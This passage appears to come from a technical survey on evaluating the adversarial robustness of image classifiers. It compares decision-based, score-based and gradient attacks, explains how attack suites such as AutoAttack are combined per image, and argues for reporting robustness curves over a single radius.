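Both attacks are unbounded, like the Carlini-Wagner attack, but they approach the decision boundary from the misclassified side. The Boundary Attack starts from random noise, which on CIFAR-10 lies at an l2 distance of about 16 or more from any photograph, over thirty times the usual radius. Because this starting image is already misclassified, the attack uses all its queries to shrink the perturbation.

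If the evaluator stops a decision-based attack too early, the output still fools the network but may lie outside the norm ball, in which case the evaluator must discard it. At the usual l2 radii of 0.5 for CIFAR-10 and 3.0 for ImageNet, more than half of HopSkipJump's untargeted results would be too large after 1,000 queries, but more than half would fit after 5,000. Fooling robust networks would require larger perturbations, so fewer results would fit.

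A success rate without a size limit is therefore even less informative for these attacks than for the Carlini-Wagner attack. *Contract And Conquer* (2026) reports a success rate of 100 percent for HopSkipJump after about 500 queries on an ImageNet ResNet-50, as expected of an attack that starts with a misclassified image. In *MixedTruth* (2026), HopSkipJump attacked a detector of synthetic sound. With 100 queries, it reached the target class for nearly every recording, but only 0.13 percent of the altered recordings met all the requirements for a valid attack.

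### Label-only and score-based attacks

Score-based attacks also work without gradients, but they use the network's logits or probabilities. These let the attack detect that a change has reduced the margin from 0.8 to 0.7, even though the label stays the same. The attack can therefore start at the original image and search inside the norm ball.

Square Attack, introduced by Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues in *Square Attack* (2019), is the best-known example and forms part of AutoAttack. It changes a randomly placed square of pixels and keeps the change if the loss improves. According to *Evaluation of Four Black-box Adversarial Attacks and Some Query-efficient Improvement Analysis* (2022), the squares shrink on a fixed schedule and the attack uses the maximum perturbation size at every step. It is therefore a bounded attack. If it fails, it returns no misclassified image, whereas an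 unsuccessful HopSkipJump run usually returns one that is too far from the original.

Scores make the search easier, but Carlini and colleagues note that a defence can also stop score-based attacks from working by thresholding the model's outputs. *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* (2026) describes a similar problem with XGBoost, a classifier built from decision trees. XGBoost's scores stay constant over regions of the input, so ZOO, an attack that estimates gradients from small differences in the loss, gets estimates close to zero and moves almost at random. A label-only attack would not depend on those differences.

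*BlackboxBench* (Zheng, Yan and colleagues, 2023) compared 29 score-based and label-only attacks published up to 2023. The strongest label-only attack was CISA, which also uses gradients from a substitute network that the attacker can inspect. Among attacks based on random search, RayS was the best label-only attack and Square Attack was the best score-based one. *Accelerating Targeted Hard-Label Adversarial Attacks in Low-Query Black-Box Settings* (2025) presents a targeted label-only attack that beats HopSkipJump and three others when allowed fewer than 1,000 queries. HopSkipJump is therefore no longer the most efficient choice, though its results are still a useful reference.

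### Comparing label-only and gradient attacks

An attacker with full access to a network can ignore the gradients and use only the labels, so the best full-access attack must be at least as strong as the best label-only attack. If a label-only attack finds smaller perturbations than a gradient attack on the same images and in the same norm, the gradient attack has overestimated the network's robustness. Carlini and colleagues regard this as strong evidence of gradient masking, but poor tuning of the gradient attack can produce the same result.

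They recommend comparing the attacks image by image. Suppose each attack succeeds on 40 of 100 images within the radius. The averages don't indicate a problem, but the label-only attack may have succeeded on 10 images that the gradient attack missed. Robust accuracy is then at most 50 percent instead of 60, and examining those 10 images may show why the gradient attack failed on them.

Brendel, Rauber and Bethge's results show why the evaluator should check the tuning first. The Boundary Attack beat the Carlini-Wagner attack on all three of their ImageNet networks, which had no defence that might mask gradients. DeepFool, a simple gradient attack, did better than both, with about 7 forward and 37 backward passes on ResNet-50. The gradients were clearly usable, so the Carlini-Wagner attack's default settings probably explain its weaker results.

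Defensive distillation does mask gradients, but the Boundary Attack still worked against it. Distillation raised the attack's median l2 distance from 1.68 to 1.81 on MNIST and from 0.13 to 0.20 on CIFAR-10. Carlini and Wagner had found similarly modest increases with the logit loss, but the Boundary Attack needed neither logits nor knowledge of how the defence worked.

The result for Mądry and colleagues' robust MNIST network was less dramatic. At an l∞ radius of 0.3, HopSkipJump succeeded on 11.0 percent of images with 50,000 queries, while an iterative gradient sign attack succeeded on 7.4 percent. Even so, gradient attacks were missing many adversarial examples on this network. *Accurate, reliable and fast robustness evaluation* later introduced a gradient attack that borrows from the Boundary Attack, starting far from the original image and moving along the boundary. At radius 0.33, it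 reduced accuracy to 49.1 percent, compared with 60.1 percent for PGD after extensive tuning. Gradients near the boundary were therefore useful, but PGD had not exploited them.

To follow up a suspicious result, the evaluator can start the newer gradient attack from the image that the label-only attack found. If it then finds a much smaller perturbation, the gradients near the boundary are usable, and the original attack probably got stuck before reaching the boundary.

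*RayS* (Chen and Gu, 2020) makes the comparison directly in the l∞ norm. The attack searches only directions in which every pixel value rises or falls by the same amount. In the two-pixel example there are four such directions, and darkening both pixels gives the smallest l∞ perturbation, 1/7. On a larger image, RayS reverses the direction for a block of pixels and uses one query to test whether the network still misclassifies the image at the best distance so far. It runs a binary search for the new distance only if the network does. On several published defences, RayS gave a lower robust accuracy than PGD, by as much as 28 percentage points. The developers had therefore overestimated how robust those defences were, whatever the reason for PGD's failure.

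### Why passing the comparison proves little

The comparison can expose a weak gradient attack only if the label-only attack is strong enough. On images with many pixels it often isn't, because a label carries so little information about direction. Simon-Gabriel, Sheikh and Krause (2021), in *PopSkipJump*, derive an approximation for the accuracy of HopSkipJump's direction estimate. For a noiseless classifier and an image exactly on the boundary, it becomes

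cos θ ≈ 1/√(1 + (d − 1)/(0.64n))

where θ is the angle between the estimated and the true direction, d is the number of pixel values and n is the number of labels. The cosine is 1 for a perfect estimate and 0 for a perpendicular one, which is useless. With the 100 labels of HopSkipJump's first round, it is about 0.27 on MNIST, 0.14 on CIFAR-10 and 0.02 on ImageNet. An equally accurate estimate takes about 49 times as many labels on ImageNet as on CIFAR-10.

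In targeted attacks on ImageNet, Carlini and Wagner's attack had an average l2 distance of 0.96 for a random target, while HopSkipJump had a median of 10.95 after 20,000 queries. The attacks were run on different networks, so the comparison is rough. But if gradient masking had raised a gradient attack's distances from 1 to 5, they would still have been smaller than HopSkipJump's.

Decision-based attacks work better with more queries, but more queries take more time. Carlini and colleagues say that attacks without gradients may well need over 100,000 queries per image. An evaluator testing at a single radius can save time by running the decision-based attack only on images that the gradient attack failed to break, since those are the only images where the gradient attack could have missed an adversarial example.

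Randomised networks cause a different problem: their label for the same image can vary, and one wrong label may ruin a binary search. In the two-pixel search from (0, −0.4), a wrong label at (0, −0.2) would send the attack into the interval between that point and the original, where there are no adversarial examples. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues measured the effect on MNIST by replacing some of the labels at random. HopSkipJump's median perturbation became almost four times as large with 5 percent of labels wrong, and six times as large with 10 percent. Repeating every query three times and taking the majority label helped, but at 10 percent the perturbations were still about twice as large as without noise.

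Their own attack, PopSkipJump, estimates the noise near the boundary and adjusts the number of queries accordingly. Its median perturbation was the same at both noise levels. Against several randomised defences, it did as well as HopSkipJump on the same networks without the randomness, so these defences added almost no robustness against label-only attacks. An evaluator who used only HopSkipJump might have concluded that the defences made the networks much more robust.

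A defence can also interfere with the boundary itself. Chen, Jordan and Wainwright point out that label-only attacks may fail if the network outputs "unknown" whenever its confidence is low, because this puts a wide band of "unknown" inputs between the classes. If HopSkipJump and the gradient attack both fail on such a network, that is weak evidence of robustness, since they may have failed for different reasons.

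## How are the attacks combined in one evaluation?

PGD, the Carlini-Wagner attack and decision-based attacks often fail on different images. Evaluators therefore run several attacks on the same images and count an image as robust only if every attack fails on it.

### The procedure

To test a robustness claim, the evaluator can proceed as follows:

1. Fix the norm, the radius ε and the set of test images.
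2. Classify the unaltered images. Those that the network gets wrong count as errors straight away, so nobody needs to attack them.
3. Run a cheap bounded attack, such as PGD, at radius ε on the correctly classified images.
4. Run an unbounded attack designed for the chosen norm on the images that survive.
5. Run a decision-based attack on the images that survive both.
6. After each attack, classify its output again and measure the perturbation. If the perturbation is larger than ε, discard it and keep the image among the survivors.
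7. Divide the number of images that survive every attack by the number of all test images, including those from step 2.

Every attack has to target the whole defence, including any detector. One valid adversarial example is enough to show that the network isn't robust on an image, so running each later attack only on the images that earlier attacks failed to break saves time without changing the final robust accuracy.

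### An example with ten images

Suppose an evaluator tests a network on ten images at an l2 radius of 0.5 and, for illustration, runs every attack on every correctly classified image. The results are:

| Image | PGD at radius 0.5 | C&W distance | Decision-based distance | Combined result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | succeeds | 0.21 | 0.30 | broken |
| 2 | succeeds | 0.33 | 0.45 | broken |
| 3 | succeeds | 0.48 | 0.61 | broken |
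| 4 | succeeds | 0.55 | 0.70 | broken |
| 5 | fails | 0.47 | 0.66 | broken |
| 6 | fails | 0.72 | 0.49 | broken |
| 7 | fails | 0.9 | 1.3 | survives |
| 8 | fails | 1.1 | 1.6 | survives |
| 9 | fails | 1.4 | 2.0 | survives |
| 10 | not run | not run | not run | misclassified from the start |

PGD breaks images 1 to 4, the Carlini-Wagner attack breaks images 1, 2, 3 and 5, and the decision-based attack breaks images 1, 2 and 6. Separately, they give robust accuracies of 5/10, 5/10 and 6/10. Together they break six images, so the combined robust accuracy is 3/10. An evaluator who did not discard the oversized Carlini-Wagner perturbations would count all nine images as broken and report 0/10.

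Running each attack only on the images that withstood the earlier ones gives the same 3/10 with 18 runs instead of 27. PGD runs on nine images, the Carlini-Wagner attack on the five that remain, and the decision-based attack on the four still left.

Image 6 needs a closer look because the decision-based attack succeeded on it and both gradient attacks failed. The evaluator could rerun the gradient attacks with more steps and random starts. If this reveals a fault, the evaluator should also attack images 7 to 9 again, because the same fault may have caused the attacks on them to fail.

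### Why the worst case for each image is the right figure

Let K be the set of correctly classified images, N the number of test images, and B_a the set of images that attack a breaks within the radius. The robust accuracy under attack a alone is

R_a = (#K − #B_a) / N

and the combined figure is

R_all = (#K − #(B_1 ∪ B_2 ∪ …)) / N

The union contains every B_a, so R_all is never higher than the lowest R_a. The two are equal only if the strongest attack breaks every image that any other attack breaks. Each of these figures is an upper bound on the true robust accuracy, and R_all is the tightest bound from these attacks.

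The three separate figures in the example average 5.3/10, which is higher than the result of the best single attack. Adding a weak attack also makes the average worse evidence. A fourth attack that broke nothing would have a robust accuracy of 9/10 and raise the average to 6.25/10, but the combined figure would stay at 3/10.

Carlini and colleagues also recommend the combined figure because it makes defences easier to compare. Without it, researchers may conclude that one defence is better against attack X and another against attack Y, which is of little use if Y is a weak attack. They add that the strongest attack alone often comes close to the combined figure. This is true of many networks, but the gap can be large.

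### Suites that cover several norms

Tramèr and Boneh ran eight attacks on MNIST networks in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*:

- For l∞, they used PGD and an early version of HopSkipJump.
- For l1, they used SLIDE, EAD and the Pointwise Attack, a label-only attack that starts from a misclassified noisy image and restores as many pixels as it can.
- For l2, they used PGD, the Carlini-Wagner attack and the Boundary Attack.

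PGD and SLIDE had 100 steps and 40 restarts. The decision-based attacks were there to detect gradient masking. Tramèr and Boneh discarded perturbations outside the ball for the Carlini-Wagner attack, EAD and the decision-based attacks, and tested each network on 1,000 images. The robust accuracies, in percent, were:

| Network trained against | l∞, radius 0.3 | l1, radius 10 | l2, radius 2 | Any of the three | Average |
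|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| l∞ | 91.1 | 12.1 | 11.3 | 6.8 | 38.2 |
| l1 | 0.0 | 78.5 | 50.6 | 0.0 | 43.0 |
| l2 | 0.4 | 68.0 | 71.8 | 0.4 | 46.7 |
| All three, on the worst example | 71.7 | 62.6 | 56.0 | 52.4 | 63.4 |

The "any of the three" column applies the same rule across norms, counting an image as robust only if no attack in any norm breaks it. Tramèr and Boneh also report the average because it shows how gains in one norm reduce robustness in another, but they consider the worst case more appropriate for security. For example, an attacker who may choose the norm can fool the l2-trained network on nearly every image, even though its average is 46.7 percent.

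Combining attacks within one norm also lowered robust accuracy. On a network trained on examples from all three norms at once, robust accuracy was 62.4 percent under EAD, the strongest l1 attack, 66.3 percent under SLIDE and 68.6 percent under the Pointwise Attack, but only 53.9 percent under the three together. On a CIFAR-10 network trained in the same way against l1 and l∞, it was 61.1 percent under SLIDE, 61.5 percent under EAD and 60.8 percent under all the l1 attacks together, because the attacks broke almost exactly the same images.

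The decision-based attacks mattered most for the l∞-trained MNIST network. At l2 radius 2, the network still classified 78.1 percent of images correctly under PGD and 78.4 percent under the Carlini-Wagner attack, but only 14.0 percent under the Boundary Attack. Tramèr and Boneh traced the gap to the network's first layer, where a few dominant filters output zero until a pixel exceeds about 0.3. Most MNIST pixels are black, with a value of 0, so these filters have zero gradient there. An l2 attack with a budget of 2 could turn four black pixels white, but the gradient is little help in choosing which four.

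Maini and colleagues used a larger suite of 15 attacks: four for l∞, eight for l2 (including PGD, DeepFool, DDN, the Carlini-Wagner attack and the Boundary Attack) and three for l1 (not including EAD). They tested the first 1,000 images of each dataset, ran most attacks with ten random restarts and took the worst case for each image. They also report accuracies at fixed radii for the unbounded attacks, which implies that perturbations larger than the radius counted as failed attacks.

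Their CIFAR-10 results show that testing a network only with the attack used to train it can overstate its robustness. A network trained with l1 PGD had 69.1 percent robust accuracy under l1 PGD at radius 12, but only 8.4 percent under the Pointwise Attack. At l2 radius 0.5, the same network had 28.9 percent under their l2 PGD and 0.1 percent under each of the Carlini-Wagner attack and DDN. The Carlini-Wagner attack was the strongest single l2 attack on their best CIFAR-10 network, which had 64.7 percent robust accuracy under it and 64.3 percent under all the l2 attacks combined.

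The choice of suite can change a network's score. Maini and colleagues tested their best MNIST network twice at the same radii. It scored 65.2 percent under an imitation of Tramèr and Boneh's suite that used no restarts, and 58.4 percent under Maini and colleagues' own suite. They attribute the difference to their restarts and their wider choice of attacks. They say that Tramèr and Boneh did not mention restarts, but Tramèr and Boneh's paper specifies 40 for PGD and SLIDE on MNIST and 20 on CIFAR-10.

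Even a suite with several norms leaves out attackers who combine different kinds of change. Tramèr and Boneh tested mixtures such as half the l∞ budget plus half the allowed rotation. On CIFAR-10, robust accuracy was 65.7 percent against an attacker who had to choose between l∞ noise and a rotation or shift, and 56.0 percent against one who could mix them. Mixing l1 and l∞ changes had a smaller effect, lowering robust accuracy from 61.1 to 58.0 percent. For a linear classifier, they prove that mixing two norms lowers the margin by no more than the better of the two pure attacks.

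### Does stopping the l2 attack stop the others?

With fixed radii, a network can withstand the Carlini-Wagner l2 attack and still fail against an l∞ attack. This contradicts Carlini and Wagner's 2016 paper, which advised developers to establish robustness in l2 on the grounds that a defence that prevents their l2 attack will also prevent their l0 and l∞ attacks. The l2-trained MNIST network kept 74.5 percent robust accuracy under the Carlini-Wagner l2 attack at radius 2, but only 0.4 percent under l∞ PGD at radius 0.3. Maini and colleagues found the same pattern in their own l2-trained network, with 69.2 percent in l2 and 0.4 percent in l∞. Some of the protection carried over on CIFAR-10, where their l2-trained network scored 61.6 percent in l2, 46.6 percent in l1 and 28.3 percent in l∞.

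The sizes of the balls explain much of this. Changing all 784 pixels of an MNIST image by 0.3 gives a perturbation with an l2 norm of 8.4, more than four times the l2 radius of 2.

Carlini and Wagner's advice makes more sense for a defence that stops their l2 attack from finding any adversarial example, however large the perturbation. Their l0 attack runs the l2 attack repeatedly, so it would fail too, and their l∞ attack uses a similar loss. But other attacks might still succeed, as the Boundary Attack did on the l∞-trained MNIST network.

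### AutoAttack

Croce and Hein designed AutoAttack so that evaluators could run a varied suite without tuning it for each defence. It counts an image as broken if any of four attacks succeeds:

- **APGD-CE** is Auto-PGD with cross-entropy, run once for 100 steps.
- **APGD-T** is a targeted Auto-PGD with a different loss. It runs for 100 steps against each of the nine wrong classes with the highest logits.
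- **FAB-T** is a targeted version of FAB with the same number of steps and targets.
- **Square Attack** uses the network's scores but no gradients, with a limit of 5,000 queries.

Auto-PGD starts with a step size of 2ε. At set points during the run, it halves the step size if fewer than 75 percent of recent steps raised the loss, or if the best loss has stopped improving. It then continues from the best image so far.

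APGD-T uses the difference of logits ratio (DLR) loss. The untargeted form of this loss divides the margin by the gap between the largest and third-largest logits and reverses the sign. If the true class, "cat", has a logit of 4.1, "dog" 3.3 and the next class 1.7, the loss is −0.8/2.4, or about −0.33. Multiplying all logits by 100 leaves this ratio unchanged, so a defence can't weaken the attack by rescaling its logits, as defensive distillation did to attacks based on cross-entropy. The targeted form compares the true class with the target instead and changes the divisor slightly.

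FAB is the only unbounded attack of the four and has the role that the Carlini-Wagner attack might otherwise have. In each step, it approximates the decision boundary as flat and finds the nearest point on it, with a bias towards the original image. It then goes slightly past that point. If the network misclassifies the resulting image, FAB saves it and moves back towards the original. In the two-pixel example, FAB would first go to (−0.126, −0.168), 5 percent beyond the boundary, where the margin is −0.05. It would then move back by 10 percent to (−0.113, −0.151), just on the correct side, and start the next step there. FAB needs no constant c, and AutoAttack compares the size of the perturbation FAB finds with ε afterwards.

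The four attacks gave the following robust accuracies, in percent, on some of the networks that Croce and Hein tested:

| Network | APGD-CE | APGD-T | FAB-T | Square | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues | 44.75 | 44.28 | 44.75 | 53.10 | 44.04 |
| CIFAR-10, bilateral adversarial training | 59.09 | 33.61 | 31.19 | 64.22 | 29.35 |
| CIFAR-10, k-winners-take-all | 39.99 | 32.34 | 79.28 | 20.44 | 18.50 |
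| MNIST, Mądry and colleagues | 90.57 | 90.57 | 93.69 | 88.56 | 88.50 |
| CIFAR-10, network trained for l2 | 74.70 | 72.91 | 73.18 | 83.10 | 72.91 |

The l2 radius in the last row is 0.5, and the other rows use the usual l∞ radii for CIFAR-10 and 0.3 for MNIST. FAB was the strongest single attack in the second row, where the developers had reported 58.6 percent. Averaging the four results would have given 47.0 percent. But FAB broke no images against k-winners-take-all, because the network's gradients are of little use. Square Attack reduced that network's accuracy to 20.44 percent.

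At the l2 radius of 0.5, FAB came within 0.3 points of the combined figure on all five CIFAR-10 networks that Croce and Hein tested. But APGD-T had already broken every image that FAB or the other two attacks broke there. So even a strong unbounded attack can add nothing to a good bounded one.

AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than the developers had reported for all but one of 49 networks without randomness, and for 13 of them the difference was more than 10 points. APGD-T was the most dependable of its component attacks and was never more than 12 points behind the best single attack. FAB fell as much as 59 points behind, Square Attack 70 and APGD-CE 89.

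Croce and Hein leave FAB out when a network's outputs are random. Like the Carlini-Wagner attack with κ = 0, FAB returns images so close to the decision boundary that a slight random change can restore the correct label. For these networks, Croce and Hein average the gradient over 20 passes at each Auto-PGD step.

### RobustBench and recent papers

RobustBench uses AutoAttack as its standard test for l∞ and l2. The documentation by Croce and colleagues includes a small run with only the two Auto-PGD attacks, in which the second attack was tried only on images that survived the first. The network classified 46 of 50 images correctly. Auto-PGD with the cross-entropy loss broke 19 of the 46, and Auto-PGD with the DLR loss broke one of the remaining 27, so robust accuracy was 26/50, or 52 percent. The program printed the largest l∞ perturbation, 0.03137, which confirmed that the attacks had stayed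 within 8/255.

To make a fixed suite of attacks more reliable, RobustBench restricts which defences it accepts. In general, a network must have nonzero gradients, give the same answer every time for the same input and not run an optimisation loop while classifying. Croce and colleagues argue that defences without these properties often make gradient attacks harder without adding much robustness. RobustBench also invites results from adaptive attacks, especially where AutoAttack issues a warning that its robustness estimate may be too high, and aims to list the best known estimate for each network.

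Scionis and colleagues describe AutoAttack as the de facto standard, and several defence papers from 2026 combine it with simpler bounded attacks. *CARD* (2026), which trains small robust networks with the help of larger ones, reports results at an l∞ radius of 8/255. An adversarially trained CIFAR-10 baseline scored 57.52 percent under the fast gradient sign method, 51.53 percent under 20-step PGD, 50.57 percent under a 20-step attack with the Carlini-Wagner loss, and 48.04 percent under AutoAttack. *Adaptive Causal Alignment for High-Confidence Adversarial Training* (2026) also uses PGD, "C&W" and AutoAttack, all with l∞ limits. In such evaluations, FAB is probably the only unbounded attack.

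*Collaboratively Guided Adversarial Robust Distillation with Teacher-Favorable Examples* (2026) adds adversarial examples transferred from three other networks. Under AutoAttack, its two CIFAR-10 networks beat the strongest earlier methods by 0.44 and 0.58 points. These gains are much smaller than the 2.5-point gap between the *CARD* baseline's results under the Carlini-Wagner loss and under AutoAttack, so the ranking of such methods could easily depend on the attack.

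*Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) reports the worst case for each image over the fast gradient sign method, two lengths of PGD and a 30-step l∞ version of C&W. This is the correct way to combine them, but all four use gradients to search the same ball, so they may miss the same adversarial examples. Carlini and colleagues warn that adding nearly identical attacks achieves little. The 2026 paper also reports AutoAttack results, which partly solves this problem.

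Some papers shorten the test to save computation. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) uses only a quarter of the CIFAR test images and leaves FAB out of AutoAttack because it was much less effective on the networks under test. Removing an attack cannot lower robust accuracy and may raise it, so comparisons with full AutoAttack results may favour networks given the shortened test. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) runs AutoAttack on 1,024 images. At a robust accuracy near 50 percent, the standard error from sampling is about 1.6 percentage points for 1,000 images, 1 for 2,500 and 0.5 for 10,000, so a small sample can expose a broken defence but is not enough to rank two similar ones.

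### Checks to report

A combined figure is only as good as the attacks behind it. Carlini and colleagues recommend checks that include the following:

| Check | Expected result |
|---|---|
| Double the number of steps | The success rate does not rise |
| Start from random points near the image | The results hardly change |
| Compare an iterative attack with a single-step attack | The iterative attack succeeds more often |
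| Increase the radius | The success rate rises |
| Remove the size limit | The success rate reaches 100 percent |
| Try random noise of the same size | It succeeds less often than the gradient attack |
| Transfer examples from a similar network | They succeed less often than the gradient attack |
| Attack the network without its defence | The attack succeeds |

For l∞ attacks at 8/255 on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet, they say that gradient attacks usually converge within 100 to 1,000 steps, although some have needed a million. They suggest at least ten random starting points, and 10,000 or more random perturbations per image for the noise test. For transfer attacks, the network used to generate the examples should resemble the defended one as closely as possible, and the examples should fool that first network with high confidence, as Carlini-Wagner examples with a high κ do.

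The doubling test needs a small change for the Carlini-Wagner attack and EAD. Their success rate without a size limit may already be 100 percent after a short run, so it can't show whether the search has converged. The evaluator should instead check whether, after doubling, the median distance falls or the attack succeeds on more images within ε. The search over c needs the same test.

Carlini and colleagues ask evaluators to report every attack and its settings, especially the number of steps. For the Carlini-Wagner attack, the settings should include the values of c, the steps for each value, the step size, κ and the number of restarts. EAD also needs β and the rule for choosing the final image. Carlini and colleagues prefer a short table of varied, well-tuned attacks to a long one of similar attacks. They also warn that an ineffective defence could still pass every check on their list.

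If all the figures come from the same images, the combined robust accuracy can't exceed the accuracy under any single attack in the suite, so readers can check reported results for consistency. Maini and colleagues report 50.3 percent under one l∞ PGD attack for their l∞-trained CIFAR-10 network but 50.7 percent under all l∞ attacks combined, so at least one of these figures must be wrong or come from a different run.

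## Should robustness be reported at one radius or as a curve?

Most robustness claims are for a single radius, and a bounded attack is a natural way to test them. But a result at one radius doesn't show how robust the network is at others, where another network may be better. One run of an unbounded attack estimates robustness at every radius, which is the main reason to run one even when a bounded attack is stronger at the claimed radius.

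### From distances to a curve

To draw the curve, Carlini and colleagues recommend sorting the adversarial examples by distance and counting, for each radius, the images whose distance is larger. In the earlier ten-image example, the Carlini-Wagner attack returned distances from 0.21 to 1.4 for the nine correctly classified images, which gives this curve:

| ε | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 | 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
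| Robust accuracy | 9/10 | 8/10 | 5/10 | 3/10 | 2/10 | 0/10 |

The perturbation for image 6 has size 0.72, so the evaluator discards it at radius 0.5 but counts it as a success at 0.75. The estimated curve can lie above the true one but never below it.

A bounded attack has to be rerun for every radius, which *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* lists as a clear disadvantage of PGD. Mura and colleagues measured the time this takes by using Auto-PGD in a binary search over the radius for each image. They started with the interval from 0 to 32/255 and halved it five times, which locates each l∞ distance to within 1/255. The search took about 20 seconds, compared with about 5 seconds for their tuned version of FMN, excluding tuning time.

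A single radius can also be too large to be informative. *Revisiting DeepFool* (2023) describes two networks that both had 0 percent robust accuracy at an l∞ radius of 8/255. Unbounded attacks still found small differences between them.

### Mean and median distance

The mean distance equals the area under the robustness curve, because each of the N images adds a strip of height 1/N and width d, where d is the image's distance. For the five images with distances 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.7 and 1.1, both are 0.48.

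Very different curves can have the same area. Suppose network A has a distance of 0.5 on each of five images, while network B has 0.1 on four of them and 2.1 on the fifth, so both means are 0.5. At radius 0.25, A is robust on all five images and B on only one. At radius 1, A is robust on none and B is still robust on one.

Mura and colleagues prefer the median because outliers affect it less. Here it is 0.5 for A and 0.1 for B. But the median is only one point on the curve, so it can rank networks differently from accuracy at a fixed radius. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (Dong, Fu and colleagues, 2019) reports both measures for eight CIFAR-10 networks. Under an iterative attack similar to PGD, the median l∞ distance was 0.016 for a network with certified training and 0.018 for one that averages its predictions over random noise. At 8/255, however, the certified network was more accurate,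 with 34.3 percent compared with 23.5 percent. Its accuracy on clean images was lower, at 66.3 percent compared with 86.1 percent.

Averages mislead when they leave out failed attacks. Suppose a thorough attack breaks four images at distances of 0.2, 0.4, 0.7 and 1.1, for a mean of 0.6. A weaker attack breaks the first two at 0.25 and 0.5 and fails on the other two. Its mean over successes is 0.375, so it looks stronger. Averaging only the perturbations inside the norm ball causes a similar problem, because that mean cannot exceed ε, however robust the network is.

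In *PDPGD* (2021), Matyasko and Chau average over successful attacks only, but this has little effect on the results because nearly all the attacks they compare succeeded on every image. (In one of these comparisons, on a robust network for a reduced version of ImageNet, EAD found smaller perturbations than PDPGD, with an average l1 distance of 40.42 against 47.87.) *Smooth Adversarial Examples* (2019) also averages over successes, but adds the success rate and a curve of success against perturbation size. A median can include failures, counted as infinite distances, as long as at least half of the attacks succeed. *Accurate, reliable and fast robustness evaluation* therefore plots no median when the success rate is below 50 percent.

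### Curves that cross

Göpfert, Göpfert and Hammer proposed treating robustness as a function of ε in *Adversarial Robustness Curves* (2019). *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective* (Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert, 2020) looked at 22 robustness papers from three leading conferences. Twelve gave results for only one radius, and only five examined a wide range of radii.

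Risse and colleagues show why this matters with small CIFAR-10 networks that other researchers had published. Converted from error rates, the robust accuracies under l∞ PGD were:

| Training method | 1/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 62% | 32% | 8% |
| Certified training | 57% | 43% | 27% |
| Wide margins plus adversarial training | 58% | 37% | 16% |
| Wide margins for several norms | 46% | 26% | 9% |

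Adversarial training ranks first at a radius of 1/255 and last at 8/255. Risse and colleagues computed their l2 curves using the Carlini-Wagner attack with ten values of c, and those curves also crossed several times.

They also prove that measuring robustness at a finite list of radii isn't enough to compare classifiers in general. For any two disjoint finite sets of radii, there are data and two classifiers such that the first is more robust at every radius in one set and the second is more robust at every radius in the other. The proof uses data constructed for the purpose, so it doesn't show how often the curves cross on real data.

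A curve can also show that training has overfit to one radius. On an MNIST network trained for an l∞ radius of 0.1, the curve's slope changed at about that radius. Risse and colleagues suggest that training may have pushed the decision boundary just past the tested radius, which would improve the score without making the network much more robust to larger perturbations.

Each norm still needs its own curve. Risse and colleagues prove that a linear classifier's curves in different norms have the same shape and differ only in scale. In the two-pixel example, every l1 distance is 1.25 times the l2 distance, ignoring the box constraint. But this factor varies between classifiers, so two classifiers' curves may cross in one norm and not in another. For neural networks, the shape of the curve can also differ between norms.

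### The benchmark by Dong and colleagues

Dong and colleagues ran the first large comparison in this report to rely mainly on curves. They tested 15 attacks on 16 defences, eight for CIFAR-10 and eight for ImageNet. For unbounded attacks such as Carlini-Wagner, they counted the perturbations that fit within each radius and discarded larger ones by substituting the original image. For most bounded attacks, they ran a binary search on ε.

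Dong and colleagues' best-known example of crossing robustness curves compares two adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks, one trained with PGD and the other with TRADES, a method that balances clean accuracy against robustness. The TRADES network was more robust at an l∞ radius of 0.05 but less robust at 0.15. They conclude that a comparison at one radius can't show that one defence is better than another.

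This crossing may have little practical importance, because both radii are well above the usual 0.031. Risse and colleagues found that in a sample of 10,000 CIFAR-10 images, the closest two with different labels are 0.27 apart in l∞. Balls around these two images start to overlap at a radius of 0.135, so at 0.15 no classifier can be robust on both. In a collection of German traffic signs, the smallest distance is 0.07, and the overlap starts at 0.035, or about 9/255. The range of radii worth comparing therefore depends on the dataset.

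Dong and colleagues also plot accuracy against the number of attack steps or queries. They regard a network whose accuracy falls to zero after 100 steps as more resistant than one whose accuracy falls to zero after 10. These plots are useful for showing how many steps or queries an attack needs, but both networks have a robust accuracy of zero. When two of these curves cross, the shorter attack may not have converged.

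The benchmark's main weakness is that it gives a separate curve for each attack instead of taking the smallest distance across attacks for each image. Some attacks were also short. The Carlini-Wagner attack ran for 100 optimisation steps for the curves over ε, far fewer than its original default, so its curves may lie well above the true ones.

### *Adversarial Frontiers*

In July 2026, Scionis and colleagues proposed replacing leaderboards at a fixed radius with curves from combinations of unbounded attacks. They tested 30 defences, 20 for CIFAR-10 and 10 for ImageNet, on 1,000 images each. They used 17 of the defences to choose the combinations and held out the other 13 to test them.

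The pool contained seven attacks: PDPGD, the related PDGD, FMN, ALMA, DDN, σ-zero and APGDmin, a new version of Auto-PGD that adjusts the radius for each image during the run. It included neither the Carlini-Wagner attack nor EAD. Every attack could also target the nine most likely wrong classes in turn, and most could restart from five random points. Each run used at most 1,000 queries, counting forward and backward passes.

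Running the whole pool on every image would be expensive, so Scionis and colleagues divided a fixed number of queries among the attacks with a greedy algorithm:

1. Start with no queries for any attack.
2. Consider every way of raising one attack's allowance, in multiples of 100 queries.
3. For each, compute the gain in AttackBench's optimality index, averaged over the 17 networks, and divide it by the number of extra queries.
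4. Make the change with the largest gain per query.
5. Repeat until the total is used up or no change helps.

They stopped at 4,000, 8,000 and 12,000 queries per image. Each larger combination contains the smaller ones, so an evaluator can start with 4,000 queries and continue later. The l2 combinations relied mainly on ALMA, PDGD and APGDmin, and the algorithm never chose DDN.

The table compares the 12,000-query combinations with AutoAttack, whose curves are straight lines between ten tested radii, on the 13 held-out networks:

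| | l1 | l2 | l∞ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Networks where the combination matched or beat AutoAttack over the whole curve | 13 | 12 | 10 |
| Average optimality of the combination | 98.9% | 99.6% | 99.6% |
| Average optimality of AutoAttack | 97.8% | 97.1% | 99.2% |
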